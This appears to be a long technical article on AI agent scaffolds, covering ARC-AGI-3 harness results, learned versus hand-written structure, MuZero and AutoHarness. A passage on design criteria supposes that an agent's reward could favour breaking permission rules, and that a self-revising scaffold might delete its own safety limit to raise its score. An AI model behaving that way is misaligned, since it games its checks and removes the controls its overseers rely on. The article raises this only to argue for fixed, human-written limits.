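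The designers also tried to make games in which knowledge from training would not help. The games contain no letters, numbers, recognisable pictures or colour conventions such as green for "go", and they avoid resembling existing games. A player needs only basic ideas, for example that objects persist, that things can fall or bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. The first level introduces the basic interaction, and later levels combine several mechanics.

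ARC Prize paid members of the public in San Francisco to play each game once, without instructions. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The common claim that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3 therefore means that every game is solvable, not that a typical person can solve them all. In the figures accompanying *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people finished the public games in 145 of 342 attempts (42%).

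### How the score works

ARC-AGI-3 measures how few actions an agent needs compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes the middle one as the baseline $h$. If there are two middle players, it uses the one who took more actions. An agent that completes the level in $a$ actions receives

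$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

If the baseline is 10 actions and the agent takes 20, the level score is $(10/20)^2 = 0.25$, or 25%. An agent that takes 100 actions gets 1%. Squaring the ratio penalises agents that try many moves until something works.

The paper's text caps a level's score at 115%, but its formula, $\min(1.15, h/a)^2$, applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%. ARC Prize's current documentation gives 1.15 as the maximum score for a level, and its software changelog for 14 April 2026 records an increase in the cap from 100% to 115%, so the version above is the current rule. The difference affects only agents that are faster than the human baseline.

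Later levels count for more. A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, and it can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the agent completed. Suppose a game has five levels with a baseline of 10 actions each. An agent takes 20, 10, 8 and 20 actions on the first four and fails the fifth. Its level scores are 0.25, 1, 1.15 (capped), 0.25 and 0, so the game score is

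$$\frac{1(0.25) + 2(1) + 3(1.15) + 4(0.25) + 5(0)}{15} \approx 44.7\%$$

With four levels completed, the score could not have exceeded 10/15, or 66.7%. The paper's formula would have given 48.1%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

In April 2026, ARC Prize also changed the baseline from the second-best human player to the median one, because a single lucky run could set too strict a standard. Together, the two changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

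The score counts only actions that affect the game, not reasoning, tool calls or memory searches. A scaffold that lets the model try out moves in code before making them can therefore raise the score without any penalty, so a comparison of scaffolds should report computing cost next to the score, as ARC Prize does.

### The Duke harness

At launch in March 2026, Opus 4.6 scored highest among frontier models in the official test, with 0.50%. ARC Prize had also hired researchers to build scaffolds for three of the public games. A team at Duke University built one that let the model run Python code on its record of past frames and actions, so it could look up what it needed without rereading everything. With this scaffold, the agent solved all three games in about as many actions as people take.

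ARC Prize then tried the scaffolds on the rest of the public games, which the researchers had not seen. In a variant of one game, TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a scaffold and 97.1% with the Duke harness. In another, BP35, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

*ARC-AGI-3* concludes from this that the model can read the frames and use the interface well enough, because otherwise it could not have scored 97.1%. That seems right, at least for TR87. The paper also concludes that results from engineered scaffolds on seen games don't carry over to unseen ones. The two examples support only the weaker claim that they don't always carry over. Neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games that the researchers had worked on, yet the scaffold carried over almost perfectly to TR87 and was useless in BP35. This is a good reason to report scaffold tests game by game, since an average of about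 49% would describe neither result.

Only two of the 14 people who tried BP35 finished it, but at least ten completed six or more of its nine levels. Access to its own history didn't give Opus 4.6 what it lacked in the early levels.

The basic idea did prove useful to others. A small open model that plays by writing and running Python won the first milestone prize in the 2026 competition. ARC Prize (2026) compares this method to the Duke harness.

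### Letting the model keep its reasoning

The scaffold changes that most affect ARC-AGI-3 scores add no information about the games. When GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private set in July 2026, OpenAI examined some of its attempts and found two problems with the official scaffold.

The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had its past moves and short notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A single frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the conversation could hold at most about 42 frames.

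OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning from earlier turns, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public set, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games. It didn't publish separate scores for the two settings, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the 25-point gain.

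ARC Prize later ran a similar comparison with GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private set. Its Standard harness is the same minimal interface for every company's models, and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness adds the memory features that the model's own developer designed, which for Astra means preserved reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at six levels of reasoning effort:

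| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The figures people usually quote, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best in each column and come from different levels of effort. At equal effort, the adapter added 36 to 81 points. Runs with the adapter were also cheaper at every level, for instance $17,332 compared with $26,098 without it at maximum effort.

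It is unclear why Astra did worse with low effort than with none in the Standard harness. ARC Prize's policy is to test with a single run, so the difference could be chance. The 61.5-point gap with reasoning turned off is also surprising, because there should be little hidden reasoning for the adapter to preserve. Compaction may account for much of that gap, but ARC Prize didn't test compaction and reasoning preservation separately.

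The score also depends heavily on the model. With only a minimal interface, the best score rose from 0.5% in March to 62.7% in September. Among later models, ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, all from November 2026. The list doesn't give the harness for each score, though the 99.95% for GPT-6 is consistent with its adapter run. Other recent models score far lower, such as Grok 4.7 at 10.05%.

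Scores this high can no longer show whether a better scaffold helps the strongest models, but the number of actions still can. In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline, and a better scaffold might lower its action count further.

### Which scaffold is the fair test

ARC Prize wants to measure how well a model handles a problem that nobody prepared it for. A person can solve a game at the testing centre without a briefing, and the foundation argues that future general AI should not need task-specific help either. If designers write strategies into a prompt, the score partly measures the designers' intelligence. A shared minimal interface also gives models from different companies the same test conditions.

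OpenAI replies that a benchmark never measures a model in isolation, because even a generic scaffold involves choices about settings and prompts. Its models are trained with access to their earlier reasoning and have the same access in ChatGPT and Codex, so removing it tests them under conditions they were not trained for. Part of the 25-point gain may therefore come from restoring those training conditions, and a model trained to rely on written notes might gain less from the same settings.

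OpenAI also had a competitive interest in the question. Anthropic's Opus 5 had set the record of 30.2% five days before OpenAI's post, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared OpenAI's 38.3% with that record, but the two models played different games. OpenAI used the public set, while ARC Prize's verified scores come from the semi-private set. ARC Prize's documents are inconsistent about which set is harder. The like-for-like comparison is between GPT-5.6 Sol's two scores on the public set.

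François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted part of OpenAI's argument. The Decoder reports that he rules out scaffolds "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or containing knowledge of its format. He allows general settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He accepts that companies will then use different settings, as long as they report the settings and the cost.

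Critics object to how people use the adapter's higher scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scores 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. Many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% in the adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. Astra's best score in the Standard harness is 62.7%, which is still a large improvement on 7.8%.

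Human testers remembered their own thoughts from one move to the next, so letting a model do the same seems fair, but the testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write its own programs and described the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses because the Standard harness is better for comparing models under identical conditions, while the adapter is better for finding out whether an agent can learn a game from its feedback. The adapter preserves the agent's reasoning, and an agent can't build on conclusions it keeps losing. However, the preserved reasoning is hidden, so outsiders can't check what the agent had learned at any point.

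### Knowledge of the game or the means to remember

A scaffold may have a large effect because people used it to tell the agent how to play or to keep the agent from forgetting. One way to find out which is to look at what the added part contains before the first move.

At one extreme, ARC Prize published a scaffold that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions. In *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, Bedi (2026) reports that a Gemini 3.7 Flash agent scored 96.42% on the public games using manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. Although no person wrote the manuals, they still gave Gemini outside knowledge. The result shows that one model can use what another has learned, but the score can't be compared with that of an agent that starts with no knowledge of the games.

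| Added part | What it contained before the first move | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of human play | Complete solutions | 100% on the public games |
| GPT-5.6's manuals | Lessons from another agent | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 96.42% on the public games |
| Perception module | Code that reads positions from the game | o4-mini in Sokoban: 1.3 to 5.3 |
| Memory module | An instruction to review the last move | Llama 4 Maverick in 2048: 44.6 to 98.1 |
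| Duke harness | Tools for searching the agent's own history | Opus 4.6: 0 to 97.1% in TR87, 0 to 0 in BP35 |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | Nothing about the games | GPT-5.6 Sol: 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games |

The perception module is a borderline case. It contains no rules or advice, but someone has to connect it to each game's program and decide which objects belong on the list. In a game with hidden rules, that choice could reveal which objects matter. Retained reasoning and compaction can be used in a new game without changes.

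A scaffold that an agent has learned for itself should be compared with a baseline that uses the same model and interface and has the provider's memory features turned on. If a learning procedure invents a memory module and scores 30 points more than a baseline that discards the model's reasoning, the module may only have restored what the baseline discarded. Astra gained more than 30 points at every level of effort from settings that its developer already offered. Karten and colleagues kept the model and interface the same when they compared a self-revising scaffold, which scored 20.54% on the public games, with another agent, which scored 8.25%.

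## Deciding which parts to learn and which to write by hand

Knowing what people supplied to an agent, and how much of its score depends on it, doesn't settle which parts the agent should learn for itself. The usual case for learning as much as possible is an argument about generality:

1. Hand-written structure contains facts about particular environments.
2. An agent that relies on those facts fails where they don't hold.
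3. A general agent will meet more environments than people can describe in advance.
4. Environment feedback can supply the structure that people leave out.

Each of these claims is partly true, and a small change to chess shows to what extent. Suppose pawns may no longer advance two squares on their first move, and nobody tells the agent. The board, pieces and notation stay the same. If the agent tries a two-square advance, the game program returns its usual illegal-move message.

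### Where the old rule is stored

A conventional chess program would contain the old rule in several places. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists the parts of Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, including hand-made features such as pawn structure and king safety, rules of thumb for which moves to examine first, a book of openings and a table of solved endgames. The code that generates moves would be wrong from the first turn, and so would most of the opening book. The endgame table would still be right for every position without a pawn on its starting square.

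Game Arena's chess scaffold, whose prompt contains no rules, would work unchanged. The old rule is in the model's weights, so deleting hand-written structure wouldn't remove it.

Some parts of a scaffold apply to more environments than others. A payoff matrix describes one game, a text map suits most grid worlds, and a notepad is useful almost anywhere. The formula for scoring hypotheses that Cross and colleagues took from psychological models of learning isn't specific to any one environment.

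*ARC-AGI-3* tested whether two of its games were too similar by checking whether one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Comparing scaffolds in the same way would show how much of their code two environments can share, which could help separate the general parts from the specific ones.

### When a stored fact is wrong

Suppose the scaffold works out the legal moves using the old rules and lets the model choose only from that list. The model picks e4, a two-square advance, and the game program rejects it. If the scaffold doesn't update its list, the model may go on to pick d4, c4 and f4. Under Game Arena's limit of four bad answers, it then loses before making a move. A model without the list might also start with e4, but after one or two rejections it could try a knight move and play on. The hand-written rule does lasting damage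 only if feedback can't override it. A scaffold that started with the same list but removed each move the game program rejected would recover just as well as having no list.

A developer could also prepare for the change by reading a catalogue of chess variants and writing a switch for each. The agent could then handle a rule it had never encountered, but only because the developer had anticipated it. The agent would still lack what *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) calls "developer-aware generalization", the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered. The more common measure, which Chollet calls system-centric, ignores the knowledge the developer put in.

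Chollet's criticism applies to learned systems as well. He argues that developers can improve a system's skill at a task with built-in knowledge or training data without making it better at unfamiliar tasks. He imagines a table that stores an action for each past situation and, in a new situation, returns the action for the most similar one. With unlimited data, the table could play any video game well, but in the altered chess it would keep recommending e4.

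Replacing written structure with learned structure can leave an agent as narrow as before. OpenAI Five, for example, learned the team game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but it could play only a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. Nobody had written its strategies by hand, yet they still failed outside the conditions it had trained in.

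### Reading the rules instead

People can't write a prompt for every environment an agent may meet, but they have already described many environments for each other. Games have rulebooks, software has documentation and laboratory equipment has manuals. An agent that can find and use these documents doesn't need its developer to restate them, and it can apply the same reading ability across different environments.

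In *SPRING*, Wu, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft. Players gather materials, make tools, eat, drink and sleep, and can unlock 22 achievements. The game came out after GPT-4's training data ended, so Wu and colleagues gave the model the LaTeX source of the academic paper that introduced it.

The scaffold first splits the paper into paragraphs and asks the model whether each one would help a player or describes the game's mechanics or strategy. For every paragraph that passes, the model lists useful facts, objects to seek or avoid, objectives, and actions with their requirements. Another model call removes duplicates. During play, the model answers nine fixed questions on every turn, including what it can see, whether its last action worked, and which of its candidate actions are possible. Its answer to the last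 question determines the action taken.

| Agent | Reward | Score | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 14.3 | 50.5% | n/a |
| SPRING with GPT-4 and the full paper | 12.3 | 27.3% | 0 |
| DreamerV3, the best reinforcement-learning system | 11.7 | 14.5% | 1 million |
| Random actions | 2.1 | 1.6% | 0 |

SPRING and DreamerV3, which learns by trial and error from rewards (reinforcement learning), differ in reward by no more than the variation between runs. SPRING is clearly ahead in score, which gives more credit for unlocking many different achievements. Without any text from the paper, SPRING's reward fell to 0.5, below that of random actions.

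The paper replaced only the rule description in the scaffold. When Wu and colleagues kept the full paper but asked the model only for an action, without the other eight questions, the reward was 2.4. The hand-written questions mattered almost as much as the paper did. People also wrote the code that turned the screen into text by matching it against stored images, and they switched it off at night because darkness made it unreliable.

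Documents leave things out, too. SPRING never placed a stone, an achievement random exploration reaches easily, because the paper it read doesn't present it as useful. *SmartPlay* (2023), a benchmark that uses the text SPRING extracted as its manual, points out that the text omits how much wood a table needs and how many stones a furnace needs. An agent could learn both by gathering a little more and trying again. *AgentKit* (2024) describes a Crafter agent that adds reflection and learning during play. It earned 80% more reward than SPRING when both used GPT-4-turbo, but this only matched SPRING's original result on GPT-4, though at 45% lower cost. The agent also had explicit planning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning.

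In the altered chess, reading would make matters worse, since every rulebook the agent could find would confirm the old rule. The claim that people can't describe every environment is strongest for unannounced changes and for environments without documentation, like the games in ARC-AGI-3.

### What feedback can and can't reveal

White normally has 20 legal first moves, eight of which are two-square pawn advances. An agent could find out which ones the new rule forbids by trying all 20, but it may need fewer tries if it forms hypotheses. After the game program rejects e4, the agent might suspect that the king's pawn is stuck, that the square e4 is closed, or that no pawn may advance two squares. If it then tries a4 and that is rejected too, the last explanation becomes much more likely. An agent without the concept of a two-square advance would have to learn a separate prohibition for each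 pawn.

Other changes are harder to detect. If the new rule allowed an extra move, such as a king jumping two squares forward, an agent would discover it only by trying the jump or seeing an opponent use it, and the opponent might not know about it either. Trying moves blindly is hopeless under a retry limit, because the move format that Silver and colleagues use for chess has 4,672 possible moves, nearly all of them illegal in any given position. A rule that made stalemate a win would be even harder to find, because evidence would appear only at the end of the rare games that reach stalemate.

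Feedback can therefore supply missing structure if the agent's actions happen to test it and the agent has suitable assumptions, usually called priors, for interpreting the result. Chollet cites the No Free Lunch theorem, under which any two optimisation algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. A learner does better than chance only because its assumptions suit the problems it gets.

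People also rely on priors. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) had people play versions of a simple game with different kinds of visual information masked. Players finished the original in about two minutes but needed more than twenty when the masking kept them from using some of their prior knowledge. The most important priors were very general, such as expecting the screen to contain objects and expecting things that look alike to behave alike. A developer who wants an agent to learn quickly has good reason to keep such assumptions, whether they come from the model's training or from a hand-written prompt.

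### From AlphaGo to MuZero

The best evidence that feedback can replace a rule description comes from a series of DeepMind programs. They all combine neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead by repeatedly simulating promising sequences of moves. Each new program needed less human input than the last.

| Program | Human input it removed | Human input it kept |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Starting point for the series | Records of human games, some hand-made Go features, the rules |
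| AlphaGo Zero | The human games and Go features | The rules, the symmetries of the Go board, search settings tuned for Go |
| AlphaZero | The symmetries and nearly all tuning for a particular game | The rules, formats for boards and moves, the typical number of legal moves, a limit on game length |
| MuZero | The rules used when looking ahead | The legal moves in the current position, the board format, how much history to show |

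AlphaGo could play only Go and began by learning from human games, as *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) recounts. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and became stronger than AlphaGo. AlphaZero then used one algorithm for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). It played a 100-game match against Stockfish without losing a game.

AlphaZero still had a perfect simulator of each game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, identify three uses of the rules in its search: working out the position after a move, listing the legal moves at each step, and recognising the end of the game. MuZero replaces all three with a learned model that has three parts:

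$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$$

The function $h$ turns the observations so far into a hidden state $s^0$. Given a possible action $a^k$, $g$ predicts the reward $r^k$ and the next hidden state. From each state, $f$ predicts which moves are promising ($p^k$) and how well the game will go ($v^k$). Training adjusts all three functions together so that their predictions match the rewards, results and search choices from actual play. AlphaZero also searches, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the important difference is where the model used in the search comes from.

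MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also set a record on 57 Atari games, for which AlphaZero's design was unsuitable. The claim that it did so "without any knowledge of the game rules" needs some qualification, because the environment supplies the legal moves in the current position. The designers also used their own knowledge of chess to choose the input. They extended the history from the last 8 positions to the last 100 so that MuZero could predict draws correctly, because a chess game can end in a draw after 50 moves by each side (100 positions) without a capture or a pawn move. In the checklist, the row for rules is therefore almost empty, but the row for observation encoding still reflects this draw rule.

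If two-square pawn advances were banned after training, AlphaZero would go on simulating them until a programmer corrected its simulator. That might take a few minutes, though the network would still need more training to judge positions well. MuZero would never play the forbidden move, because it receives the list of legal moves. But its search would keep including two-square advances in later positions until it had trained on enough games under the new rule. MuZero's hidden states have no set meaning and contain no readable pawn rule that a programmer could edit to speed this up.

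Learning from scratch also took a great deal of play. AlphaZero's chess training used 44 million games, which 5,000 of Google's specialised processors generated in nine hours. MuZero's best Atari results came from 20 billion frames per game, more than ten years of continuous play at normal speed. A version designed to need less data used 200 million, or about 39 days.

The learned model's accuracy limits how far ahead an agent can usefully plan. In Go, MuZero kept improving when given 100 times as much search time as it had during training. In Atari, it stopped improving at about 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect this was because its model of those games was less accurate.

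The series produced a general learning procedure, but Silver and colleagues still trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on chess can't play Go well. By contrast, a single language model can attempt chess, Go and Crafter, but it will keep making the same mistakes from game to game until a developer adds a way for it to learn.

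### The Bitter Lesson and its critics

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton (2019) argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. His examples come from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Built-in knowledge helps at first, he writes, but progress then levels off, and the added complexity makes it harder to benefit from cheaper computing. He recommends building in only the methods for finding structure, mainly search and learning, so that agents can "discover like we can".

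Deep Blue supports Sutton's argument less clearly than he suggests. He treats its 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov as a triumph of massive search over human understanding. Deep Blue did search on a huge scale, but according to Silver and colleagues, programs of its type also judged positions using features that grandmasters had designed. AlphaZero supports his case better because it used no such features and examined about a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish.

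Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, replied a week later in *A Better Lesson*. His central objection is that learning moves human work elsewhere without eliminating it. People design the network, choose the training procedure and assemble the data. Image recognition, one of Sutton's examples, relies on convolutional networks, whose designers built in the assumption that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Brooks thinks making a network learn this from scratch would take an absurd amount of resources. He wants researchers to compare the total resources each approach uses, including computation, energy and human ingenuity.

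Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, had already argued that DeepMind overstated its claims of learning from a blank slate. Silver and colleagues' own list of the domain knowledge in AlphaZero supports this, since it includes not only the rules but also a network whose layout matches the grid of the board. However, one of their side experiments supports Sutton's view. When they replaced the structured format for chess and shogi moves with a plain list of all possible moves, training was slightly slower but the final strength was almost identical.

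For someone building an agent, Sutton's and Brooks's arguments are partly compatible. The historical pattern Sutton describes is a reason to expect that hand-written strategy advice will lose its value as models improve, as much of the scaffolding for Pokémon did. Brooks's objection is a reason to be suspicious when a paper reports that an agent designed its own scaffold, because someone still chose the tasks, the scoring and the procedure for making revisions. Those choices belong in the inventory.

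Both essays are mainly about fields where researchers can measure success and repeat a failed attempt. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, acknowledge that agents like AlphaZero worked in simulations with a single precise reward and did not move on to open-ended real-world problems. They expect future agents to do so by learning from measurable consequences, such as a user's heart rate and sleep for a health assistant or exam results for a language tutor.

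These signals come from the environment, so they can correct mistaken human opinions, but they are slower and less exact than the rejection of an illegal chess move. A student's exam result, for example, arrives after months of lessons and doesn't show which lesson helped. Silver and Sutton point out that a new drug still needs trials that can't be completed overnight.

### Criteria for choosing

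Developers should first check how much the part varies between environments. One parser for chess notation works for every chess game, so having an agent learn it gains little. Strategies vary between opponents, and no developer can write them down beforehand, so the agent has to learn them. If the part varies but a reliable document describes it, the agent should start from the document and use feedback to correct it.

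The number of environments affects the cost as well. Suppose it takes $w$ hours to write the part by hand for each environment. A learning procedure takes $L$ hours to build and then costs the equivalent of $c$ hours in each environment for trials and mistakes. If both versions work equally well, learning is cheaper over $n$ environments when

$$L + nc < nw, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad n > \frac{L}{w-c} \quad (w > c)$$

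With $w = 10$, $L = 200$ and $c = 2$, learning costs less once there are more than 25 environments. If mistakes are so expensive that $c$ is at least as large as $w$, learning is never cheaper. These numbers are invented, but to do the calculation a developer has to count the costs that Brooks says people leave out.

**Feedback should be easy to get and exact.** *ARC-AGI-3* similarly describes current reasoning models as able to automate a field if they know enough about it and can check their answers exactly. Illegal moves and failing software tests give exact feedback. Customer satisfaction doesn't, because it depends on many things besides the agent's last change. Even exact feedback is of little use if it arrives too rarely, as it does for the stalemate rule.

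**Mistakes should be reversible.** A chess agent can lose a million practice games without harming anyone, but an agent can't take back a confidential file it sent to the wrong person. ARC-AGI-3 uses its count of actions to cover risk as well, on the reasoning that fewer actions expose an agent to fewer hazards. That works in games where a bad move can be corrected with a few more moves. The count would be a poor measure of risk for an agent with access to a bank account, since a single payment can do more damage than a thousand page views. If a simulator or a copy of the system is available, the agent can learn there first, although a part that works in the copy may fail in the original.

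**People should write the parts that must be guaranteed or open to inspection**, such as permissions, spending limits and stop conditions, even if the other criteria favour learning. An agent that learned from feedback which files it may not upload would have to upload some of them first. Its reward might also favour breaking the rule, because asking for permission takes time and the user may refuse. And a learned rule that held in a thousand test cases may still fail in the next. If the payment code refuses any amount above a set limit, the limit holds whatever the model writes, provided the agent has no other way to pay.

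Silver and Sutton see some safety advantages in learning. An agent that learns from experience could notice that its behaviour worries people and adjust, whereas a fixed program may become unsuitable as the world changes. They also propose letting users' reactions adjust the agent's reward over time. But they concede that perfect alignment isn't guaranteed, and that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods. Learned caution is useful in situations that nobody foresaw, but the actions that would do the most harm still need fixed limits.

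| Part | Varies between environments? | Feedback | Can mistakes be undone? | Sensible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser for chess moves | No | Immediate and exact | Yes | Write |
| Rules of a documented game | Yes | Often exact | Yes | Read, then correct from feedback |
| Rules of an undocumented game | Yes | Exact for the moves the agent tries | Usually, by restarting | Learn |
| An opponent's strategy | Yes | Clear after each round | Yes, in practice games | Learn |
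| Layout of an unfamiliar website | Yes | Immediate | For browsing, yes | Learn |
| Permission to pay or upload files | Depends on the user | Late and ambiguous | Often not | Write |
| Limit on time, money or repeated actions | Somewhat | Late | Not once spent | Write |

A module may need to be split before these criteria give a clear answer. An agent that books travel can learn how each airline's website works while a hand-written check controls the final payment. In the Pokémon Yellow run, Gemini could have kept writing its own menu tools while a fixed limit on identical actions stopped it from repeating one long before the 842nd attempt. Such a limit protects against failures only if it is outside the code the agent can revise. Otherwise, a procedure that rewrites the scaffold to raise the score may remove the limit as the easiest improvement.

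## Learning which actions are legal

In the altered chess game, the agent could detect the ban on two-square pawn advances only because the game program rejected them. Such rejections are enough for an agent to learn which actions the environment accepts in a given position, a small but useful part of a game's rules. Knowing which actions are legal doesn't let the agent predict what happens after a move, which requires a full rule model that is harder to learn.

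Language models lose many games by making illegal moves. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, reports that illegal moves caused 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in a Game Arena chess competition. Even a modest error rate can make a model lose most long games. In the slides *Code Synthesis for Improving Agentic Decision Making*, co-author Murphy (2026) reports that 84% of Flash's moves were legal in another version of chess. If each move independently had a 16% chance of being illegal and one illegal move lost the game, Flash would get through 20 moves about 3% of the time.

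A programmer could write a legality check for chess, but would have to write another for every new game. Lou and colleagues had Flash write the checks and correct them using the game's responses.

### Writing and revising the code

In AutoHarness, the model writes two Python functions while its weights stay frozen. `propose_action` takes the text of the current position and returns a move. `is_legal_action` takes the position and a move, and returns true or false. People fixed the functions' names, inputs and outputs, so AutoHarness learns the code inside them.

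Training repeats four steps:

1. The proposer plays in ten copies of the game at once, for up to 1,000 steps. Finished games restart automatically, and play stops if the code crashes or makes an illegal move.
2. A component called the critic receives up to five of the failed steps and groups their errors.
3. The refiner, a call to Flash, reads the old code and the errors and writes a new version.
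4. The new version plays, and its score is the share of its moves that were legal. Training ends when a version scores 1.0 or time runs out.

Comparing the checker's answer with the game's response shows which function to rewrite. If the checker accepted a move that the game rejected, both the proposer and the checker are wrong, and the refiner rewrites both. If the checker also rejected the move, the refiner rewrites only the proposer.

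### Choosing which version to revise

A revision can make the code worse, so AutoHarness keeps every version in a tree and chooses one to revise at each iteration. Always choosing the best version could waste many attempts on a program that is nearly right but hard to fix. Lou and colleagues use a method from Tang, Hu and colleagues (2024), *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff*, based on Thompson sampling. For each version, the method keeps a probability distribution over $\theta$, the chance that revising it will produce a correct program:

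$$\theta \sim \mathrm{Beta}\big(1 + Ch,\ 1 + C(1-h) + N\big), \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{1 + Ch}{2 + C + N}$$

Here $h$ is the version's score, $N$ counts its unsuccessful revisions so far, and $C$ sets how much the score matters. At each iteration the method draws one random value of $\theta$ for every version and revises the version with the highest draw. High scores make a version more likely to win, failed revisions make it less likely, and no version ever drops out completely. (Tang and colleagues print $2C$ instead of $C$ in the denominator of the mean, which doesn't follow from their distribution.)

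An invented run on tic-tac-toe, with squares numbered 0 to 8 and $C = 1$ as in AutoHarness, shows how this works:

- **Version 1** answers "4" where the game expects "[4]", and its checker accepts any digit. The game rejects the first move, so $h = 0$. The checker was wrong too, so the refiner rewrites both functions.
- **Version 2** adds the brackets but ignores which squares are occupied. Suppose 70% of its moves are legal. Its mean is $1.7/3 \approx 0.57$, compared with $1/4 = 0.25$ for version 1, so the search will probably revise version 2 next.
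- **Version 3**, made from version 2, crashes when it reads the board and scores 0. Version 2 now has one failed revision and its mean falls to $1.7/4 \approx 0.43$. Version 3 has a mean of 0.33, so the search may try to repair the crash but is more likely to return to version 2.
- **Version 4**, also made from version 2, has a checker that recognises occupied squares. Its proposer still confuses rows and columns and sometimes picks one. The checker correctly rejects those moves, so the refiner rewrites only the proposer, and the next version makes no mistakes.

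The actual tic-tac-toe run took four iterations.

With $C = 1$, the search moves away from promising code quickly. After three failed revisions, a version with a score of 0.9 has a lower mean than an untried version with a score of 0. With $C = 20$, the same drop would take almost 400 failed revisions.

Tang and colleagues found that their method typically needed 1.5 to 5 times fewer model calls than simpler ways of choosing, though it saved none on introductory programming problems. Lou and colleagues didn't compare the method with a simpler loop, so its contribution to AutoHarness is unknown. The method can't have mattered in about a quarter of the games, because training took only one step. Later methods use more information than a score and a count. For example, *Make Every Expansion Count* (2026) describes a method that learns from the content of a proposed edit whether the edit is worth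 pursuing.

### Filter, verifier or complete policy

An agent can use the finished functions in three ways.

| Use | How the agent chooses a move | What happens if the code is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | The code lists legal moves and the model ranks them | The model can't choose a legal move that is missing from the list |
| Verifier | The model proposes a move and the code checks it; after a rejection, the model tries again with a warning in its prompt | A lax checker lets illegal moves through, and a strict one blocks good moves |
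| Complete policy | The code chooses, with no call to the model | The agent may play badly as well as illegally |

Lou and colleagues mainly tested the verifier, which leaves strategy to the model. Carter Wendelken, a co-author, said in a talk that they had not explored the filter much (transcript in Snorkel AI, *Code World Models and AutoHarness for LLM Agents*, 2026).

### How well the verifier worked

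The games came from *TextArena* (Guertler, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a collection of text games that share one programming interface. Lou and colleagues used all the one- and two-player games except nine that involve free-form text, which left 145. Many of these are variants of the same game, so there are about 55 distinct games. Thirteen are versions of the dice game Pig.

Training took 14.5 iterations on average in the 32 games later used to test complete agents. Chess took 64 and Othello 62. The number varied widely even between versions of one game. The board game Breakthrough took two iterations in its standard version and 136 on a small board. A smaller board shouldn't make the rules harder to learn, so luck in the search probably matters a lot.

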